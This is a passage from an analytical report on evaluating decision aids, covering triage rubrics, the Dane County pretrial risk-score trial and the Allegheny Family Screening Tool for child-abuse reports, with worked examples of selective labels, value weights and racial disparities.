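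That gain is small compared with the 52-point lead over physicians that Brodeur and colleagues reported for o1-preview on the same cases. The two results can't be combined into a three-way comparison, though, because o1-preview and GPT-4 are different models. They don't show how physicians would have scored with o1-preview's help, or whether physicians would have ignored most of it, as those in the diagnosis trial seem to have done with GPT-4.

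Giving points for every reasonable answer works for questions such as which tests to order, because a doctor can order several. It works less well when one choice excludes another. If a triage rubric gave one point for a good argument for treating patient A first and one for a good argument for treating patient B first, an AI aid that presented both arguments would earn two points. A medic who chose A and explained why would earn only one, even though she decided whom to treat first and the aid did not.

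A rubric for contested decisions should therefore require a choice and give the same credit for any defensible one. It can award separate points for using the right facts and for recognising the case against the choice. The panel should write next to each acceptable plan the values under which it is best, such as "A first if w is above 0.75", so that graders can check whether a team's choice follows from its stated values. The rubric should also deduct points for plans that are wrong at every value of w. Otherwise, a team could include a dangerous suggestion in a long answer without losing points.

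A Delphi process may also eliminate the views a service most needs to keep. If four of five panel members set w below 0.75, the fifth might give up on "A first" after a round or two, and a medic who chose that plan would get no credit. The panel should record each plan it dropped and how many members originally supported it.

### Outcomes and selective labels

When experts disagree on the right answer, a service could judge decisions by patients' outcomes instead, but it sees only what followed the choice someone made. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can record. For example, a court later learns whether police rearrest the people a judge releases, but not what people required to post cash bail would have done if released without it.

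Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial solution using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release on a signature or cash bail. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. The researchers analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

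Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a missed risk is a release that ends in a new arrest. Only the judge's missed risks are visible, but the invented figures below show how the trial can still measure the change in both kinds of error.

| | Released, no new arrest | Released, new arrest | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, judge alone | 560 | 190 | 250 |
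| 1,000 cases, judge with the score | 570 | 180 | 250 |

The cases were assigned at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge alone released 560 of them and imposed unnecessary bail on the other N − 560. With the score, the judge released 570 and imposed unnecessary bail on N − 570. The score therefore prevented 10 cases of unnecessary bail, whatever N is, as well as 10 missed risks.

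Besides random assignment, the argument depends on two assumptions: that showing the judge the score affects what defendants do after the hearing only by changing the judge's decision, and that one case does not influence the next. The researchers used first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. The first is somewhat doubtful, because the trial's final report says prosecutors and defence lawyers also had the score when the judge did. A lawyer might have warned a client about a high score, and the client might then have behaved differently.

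In the trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Neither kind of error changed significantly.

### Letting the score decide

No one in the trial let the score decide alone, so the researchers could only work out a range for how well it would have done. In 659 of the 943 cases the judge decided without the score, the decision matched what the score would have recommended. In another 195, the judge released people for whom the score would have recommended cash bail, and court records show what they did. In the remaining 89, the judge set cash bail where the score would have recommended release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved under the score's recommendation.

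Let ℓ be the harm of one case of unnecessary bail relative to one missed risk. Suppose, to invent the missing detail, that the police arrested 60 of the 195 again and not the other 135. Suppose also that k of the 89 would have faced a new arrest if released. Letting the score decide adds 135 cases of unnecessary bail and avoids 60 missed risks among the 195. Among the 89, it adds k missed risks and avoids 89 − k cases of unnecessary bail:

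extra harm from the score = 135ℓ − 60 + k − (89 − k)ℓ

| ℓ | Extra harm if k = 0 | Extra harm if k = 89 | Who decides better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −37 | 96.5 | Unclear |
| 1 | −14 | 164 | Unclear |
| 2 | 32 | 299 | The judge |

For someone who thinks unnecessary bail is twice as bad as a missed risk, the judge does better whatever the 89 people would have done. We can't tell from the same records whether the judge does better for someone who thinks it is half as bad.

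In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge alone does better at limiting errors about new crime if ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that, the comparison is unclear. The 2024 version gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is probably low because violent crime was rare, at 5% of cases. If only violence counts, almost all cash bail is unnecessary, and the score recommended more of it than the judge imposed.

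According to the abstract, replacing the judge with the score gives worse classification. That claim is too strong for new crime if both errors count equally (ℓ = 1). The researchers also found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better, but this is weak evidence against the score. In the example above, the score could be clearly better only if the police had rearrested more than 89 of the 195, because a cautious analyst must allow that all 89 people whose outcomes are unknown might have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both halves of the trial, but the unknown cases still make it hard to show that any aid is better.

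With this method, researchers can use one trial to test aids that didn't exist when the trial began. They gave the same case details to Llama 3, an older Meta model, and found that it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. A medical service could likewise use one set of records to test its aid at both w = 0.6 and w = 1.

Triage would need a different design in two respects. First, casualties compete for the same medic, so treating A changes what happens to B. Access to the aid should therefore be randomised by incident or exercise, not by casualty. Second, the method grades a decision only by what would happen without the intervention, which means release in bail cases and would mean no early treatment in triage. Without early treatment, A has a 90% chance of dying and B 40%. Grading medics on whether they identified the casualty most likely to die untreated would favour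 A even if treatment did nothing for him. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a correct decision may depend on the outcomes of both options, and that estimating this takes stronger assumptions.

### When the decision barely affects the outcome

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found that the aid changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, release on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. But new crime was almost the same with the aid (28%) as without it (27%). Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

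Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but aren't certain of either. The scores may have been poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would have behaved differently depending on the decision. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented very little crime, and much of the bail that the earlier analysis counted as correct prevented nothing.

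Before a service spends years testing a decision aid, it should find out how much the decision can change. It should also wait for the test results before adopting the aid. Dane County began giving the PSA score to the court in all eligible in-custody cases on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report on its randomized trial came out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had announced the change.

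### Consistency, time and who bears the losses

Some useful measures don't require anyone to grade the choices. One is how often a medic contradicts herself when she sees the same pair of casualties again, and another is how often two medics choose differently. Earlier, two medics contradicted themselves on 18% of pairs and disagreed on 30%, which implied a stable disagreement on about 19%. Suppose that with the aid, they contradict themselves on 6% and disagree on 20%. The same formula gives a stable disagreement of (0.20 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.12), or about 16%. This is only slightly lower than before, so the aid has mostly made each medic more consistent.

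The remaining 16% disagreement may be intended if the service let its medics choose w. If the service set w itself, most of that disagreement should have disappeared, and the service should find out why it hasn't.

Evaluations can easily leave out time, even though it is easy to measure. In Goh and colleagues' management trial, GPT-4 added about 119 seconds per case, which is a reasonable delay for better advice in a clinic. A triage exercise should let simulated casualties get worse while the medic reads, so that slow advice lowers the survival figures as it would in reality.

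An average improvement can also hide harm to some groups. In the bail trial, the score used neither race nor sex, but basing decisions on the score alone would have caused significantly more unnecessary bail among non-white people and among men. The results for white people and for women were unclear. Women made up only about a fifth of the cases, so the trial could easily have missed a difference among them. A triage service should report survival separately for groups with reason to fear unequal treatment, such as people who were disabled before the attack and casualties from the other side.

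### A scorecard with several value weights

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by their severity, since overall accuracy can be high despite a few disastrous errors. For a contested decision, no single set of weights will satisfy everyone, but a service can publish results under several.

The scorecard below covers an invented exercise with 100 pairs of casualties. In each pair, one casualty would survive with a severe disability and the other would recover fully. Total value counts each survivor with a disability as w and each survivor without one as 1. The aid uses w = 0.6 throughout.

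| | Medic alone | Aid alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with a disability, out of 100 | 32 | 18 | 30 |
| Survivors who recover fully, out of 100 | 69 | 82 | 74 |
| Total value at w = 0.6 | 88.2 | **92.8** | 92.0 |
| Total value at w = 0.8 | 94.6 | 96.4 | **98.0** |
| Total value at w = 1 | 101 | 100 | **104** |
| Choices that are wrong at every w | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Different choice when a pair is repeated | 18% | 0% | 6% |
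| Two medics choose differently | 30% | – | 20% |
| Typical time per decision | 40 seconds | 1 second | 55 seconds |

The team is best when w is above about 0.67, and the aid alone is best below that. As the first two rows show, the aid alone saves eight more people who recover fully than the team does, but loses twelve more who would have lived with a disability.

This table puts the aid at a slight disadvantage because the aid was set to w = 0.6 even in the rows that judge it by 0.8 and 1. The aid is easy to rerun, so the service should add a column with its results at each setting. An aid set to 1 might match or beat the team at w = 1, which would mean the medic helped mainly by correcting a bad setting.

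If the service counted actual deaths, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the medic's 101 survivors and the team's 104 by about nine. The service would need roughly 3,700 pairs in each arrangement to distinguish a difference this small from chance. Scoring each choice by the casualties' forecast chances of survival removes much of this variation, provided the service has already checked the forecasts against outcomes.

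Before the exercise, the service should choose weights that cover the whole range that the law and its own policy allow. If one arrangement is best across that range, people who disagree about w can still agree to adopt it. If the range includes 0.6, they can't do that here, so whoever has the authority to set w should also decide whether the aid works alone.

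## A system in use: screening child-abuse reports in Allegheny County

Nearly all the triage evidence comes from written cases and virtual casualties, but child protection has a decision aid in use on real cases. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate.

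### The decision and why screeners disagree

The county receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to the *FY 2025-2026 Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025) from its Department of Human Services (DHS). State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. For the other reports, about four-fifths of the total, workers called screeners decide whether to investigate. Most of these reports concern neglect, including unsafe or dirty homes, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) describes as harder to gauge. Screeners send a little under half of these reports for investigation.

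Either mistake can do serious harm. An investigator visits the home and may question teachers and relatives, which can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. But a child nobody visits may be hurt or killed. Across Pennsylvania, officials confirmed 45 deaths and 95 near-deaths from child abuse in 2025, according to Pennsylvania DHS's *Shapiro Administration Continues to Support Child Welfare System and Keep Kids Safe*.

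Screeners may disagree because a caller was vague or they are tired, but they may also disagree about how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate needlessly. Suppose two screeners agree that a child has a 7% chance of being in serious danger. One thinks missing the danger is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, so she should investigate whenever the chance is above 5%. The other thinks it is 9 times as bad, so his threshold is 10% and he should dismiss the report.

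Before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), in a summary of research on the tool. The county presents this as a sign of inconsistency. However, "risk" here means the tool's own score, calculated afterwards, so the figures may partly show that screeners considered things the score leaves out. Screeners also had little chance to learn from mistakes. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report that they did not normally find out what happened to the families. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, as the paper discloses.)

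### What the score predicts

For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports about the family and involvement with courts and jails. It does not use race as an input. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

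The scores are ranks, each covering a twentieth of the children in the data used to build the tool. A score of 18 puts a child among the riskiest 15%, but it doesn't mean removal is 90% likely. So neither of the two screeners above could compare the score directly with their own threshold.

Removal is also only a proxy for harm. A court may remove a child who would have been safe at home, while another child may be harmed without any official noticing. A child who was in danger may stay home safely because the family accepts help. For reports that nobody investigated, the records can't show whether an investigation would have led to removal, which is the selective labels problem again.

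The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A hostile neighbour who kept calling, for example, could have raised a family's score.

The county has not always described the proxy clearly. An older version of Allegheny County DHS's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that a higher score means a greater chance of placement outside the home. The current version says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Readers who take this literally will think the tool predicts harm itself, rather than a proxy for it.

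### Who decides

The tool only informs the screener in some cases, but in others it sets a default decision. The county described these rules in 2024:

| Highest score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor agrees to dismiss the report |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | A low-risk notice without a number | Dismiss, though staff can still investigate |
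| Any other combination | The score | None |

Choosing 18 as the threshold was partly a value judgement. A threshold of 16 would lead to more investigations, some of which would find children in danger while others would trouble families needlessly. The county set the threshold for all its screeners but left them and their supervisors considerable freedom over individual reports. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default to investigate in 61% of flagged reports, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

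Investigators never see the score. This is a sensible precaution, because an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might be quicker to recommend removing a child, which would make the prediction more likely to come true.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to find out whether screeners followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, up to December 2017.

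Screeners took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that a correct score would have flagged as high-risk, up from 58% before. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services for more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports.

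This is some of the best evidence against Green's view that people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them. Screeners may not have noticed the fault, though. They had heard the call and could still look up the family's correct records, so a screener who formed her own opinion would have tended to pick the same reports without suspecting that the score was wrong.

Screeners had more trouble disregarding overstated scores. Except at the highest scores, there was no clear evidence that they investigated reports with overstated scores less often than reports with correct ones. Most of the errors were small. These screeners had also learned to do the job without a score, so De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who joined later would do as well.

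### What screeners know and the score does not

The score summarises county records, so it can't take account of what the caller has just seen, such as a toddler alone in the street. In a 2022 study summarised by Allegheny County DHS, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners. They found that screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family and why, which helped them decide whether to follow or overrule the score.

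The county takes this as a sign that screeners use the tool prudently, but the same study found that they didn't know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to work it out. A screener who doesn't know what the score includes can easily count the same fact twice. If she raises her estimate of the danger because the file shows three earlier reports, she may not realise that those reports have already raised the score.

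Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to override it. Requiring extra work will make overrides rarer, even when the screener's reasons are equally good. The county says it will develop better training and give screeners feedback on their overrides. It is also considering separate scores for different outcomes, which could help screeners see what each score predicts.

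### Racial disparities

Before the tool was introduced, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children than for reports involving only White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, to about 7.6. For reports with scores from 18 to 20, they estimate a reduction of 6.0 points, from 9.2 to about 3.2. These estimates assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, which is plausible but cannot be proved without a randomised trial.

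A study found racial disparities in which children the tool flagged for mandatory neglect investigations, according to an Associated Press report summarised in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. The county replied that social workers can override the tool.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the effects of those overrides in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide by itself. That is true, but the comparison is needed to tell what the screeners contribute.

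The two findings are compatible. The tool and its default may lead screeners to treat Black and White families with the same score more alike. A gap would remain because Black families receive high scores more often, but screeners can reduce it by overriding some of those scores. Automating the decision could therefore widen the gap, even though introducing the tool seems to have narrowed it.

The tool may also have made screeners more consistent with each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, among 29 screeners, racial gaps varied less from one screener to another after the launch. But the analysis included anyone who had handled at least 20 reports in each period, a small enough number that some of the original variation may have been chance. An earlier evaluation found no noticeable effect on consistency, according to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

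### Whether children are better off

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated how often screeners made each kind of mistake. The table gives their results per 1,000 neglect reports.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child removed within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |
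| Investigated, but no child removed within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |

All the rates fell, which the researchers take as a sign that the tool improved decisions for both groups. The rates in the first row fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. But the study's figures imply that removals within six months also fell in abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score, by about a quarter for White children and a fifth for Black children. Much of the improvement in the first row could therefore reflect fewer removals overall, with no change in how many endangered children screeners missed.

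The fall in unconfirmed allegations is more convincing, because the share of allegations that went unconfirmed rose among abuse reports. But a family may benefit from an investigation that confirms nothing, and confirming neglect may not make the child safer.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a later evaluation by two Stanford researchers. They compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. After the county introduced the tool and related policy changes, families it had investigated were less likely to be reported again within six months, and their children were less likely to be removed from home. The county suggests that better screening contributed. But about a year of the later period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when schools were often closed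 and teachers had fewer chances to notice neglect.

The best evidence on harm to children comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills randomised workers' access to a similar score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries. This is a much better measure than removal, which depends on the decisions of child-protection staff and judges. *Better Together* (2025), a paper on the experiment, reports that access also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The trial shows that a score can help protect children, but it doesn't show that Allegheny's rules do, because the Colorado tool had no default to investigate and only 4% of the children in Larimer's system were Black, whereas about half of Allegheny's reports involved Black children.

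### Disability and poverty

The tool's early version used behavioural-health records from public services, so a parent treated through the county could have a record that a parent with a private therapist would not. The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that US Justice Department lawyers examined the tool after concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities.

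The evaluations described above don't compare families with and without disabilities, so they can't settle this dispute. Checking outcomes such as injuries would be better than checking only whether disabled and non-disabled parents with the same score lose their children equally often. If judges were too quick to remove children from disabled parents, a score that accurately predicted those removals would still pass the second check.

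De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with scores high enough for a flag, investigation rates did not seem to depend on how poor the neighbourhood was. This suggests that screeners treated those families alike, but it doesn't show whether poor families were more likely to get high scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself contributes to maltreatment. If so, even an accurate tool would flag poor families more often. But a family that can't afford a safe home may need rent money more than an investigation, and the county acknowledges in its own plan that many calls reflect needs such as housing. Participants in discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held in 2022 said the money spent on such tools would be better given to families. Much of this dispute is therefore about what the county should do with a high score, which a more accurate tool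 would not resolve.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019) argues that the tool widened "the net of coercive, traumatic state intervention" without evidence that children were safer. The overall increase in investigations was small. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a rate of about 45% both before and after the launch, and the later Stanford evaluation found a rise of 2 percentage points. But the Stanford evaluation also found that high-risk families became substantially more likely to be investigated, so the objection is stronger for them.

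The county defends the tool by citing an independent ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The county also cites a Californian comparison of a similar model with a manual risk assessment. Among the 7% of children whom each method rated most at risk, 74.9% of the model's group entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of the manual group. This is a good reason to prefer the model for predicting placements, but it doesn't resolve critics' objection to using placements as the target.

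### The tool in 2026

In September 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using an algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, in both cases partly because of concerns about race.

The Justice Department's inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026). The source is an advocacy newsletter, so the claim needs confirmation. The newsletter also reports that the federal government had invited child-welfare agencies to apply for up to ten grants to test predictive tools.

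### What years of use revealed

It would have been unethical to show screeners false scores about real children as an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how screeners respond to such scores only because the tool malfunctioned and the county was open about it. Other services should keep the advice their tools display and the data needed to recalculate it, so that they can learn from their tools' faults.

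The county has also changed the aid while using it. It introduced a low-risk default in November 2018 and widened it less than a year later. It also replaced the prediction model more than once. Each change can alter the balance between missed danger and needless investigations, so a study from 2017 can't show how well the present arrangement works.

Some effects also fade. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in investigations fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then grew again, although the improvement lasted among the highest-scoring reports. A triage exercise of a few days would have captured only the initial fall.
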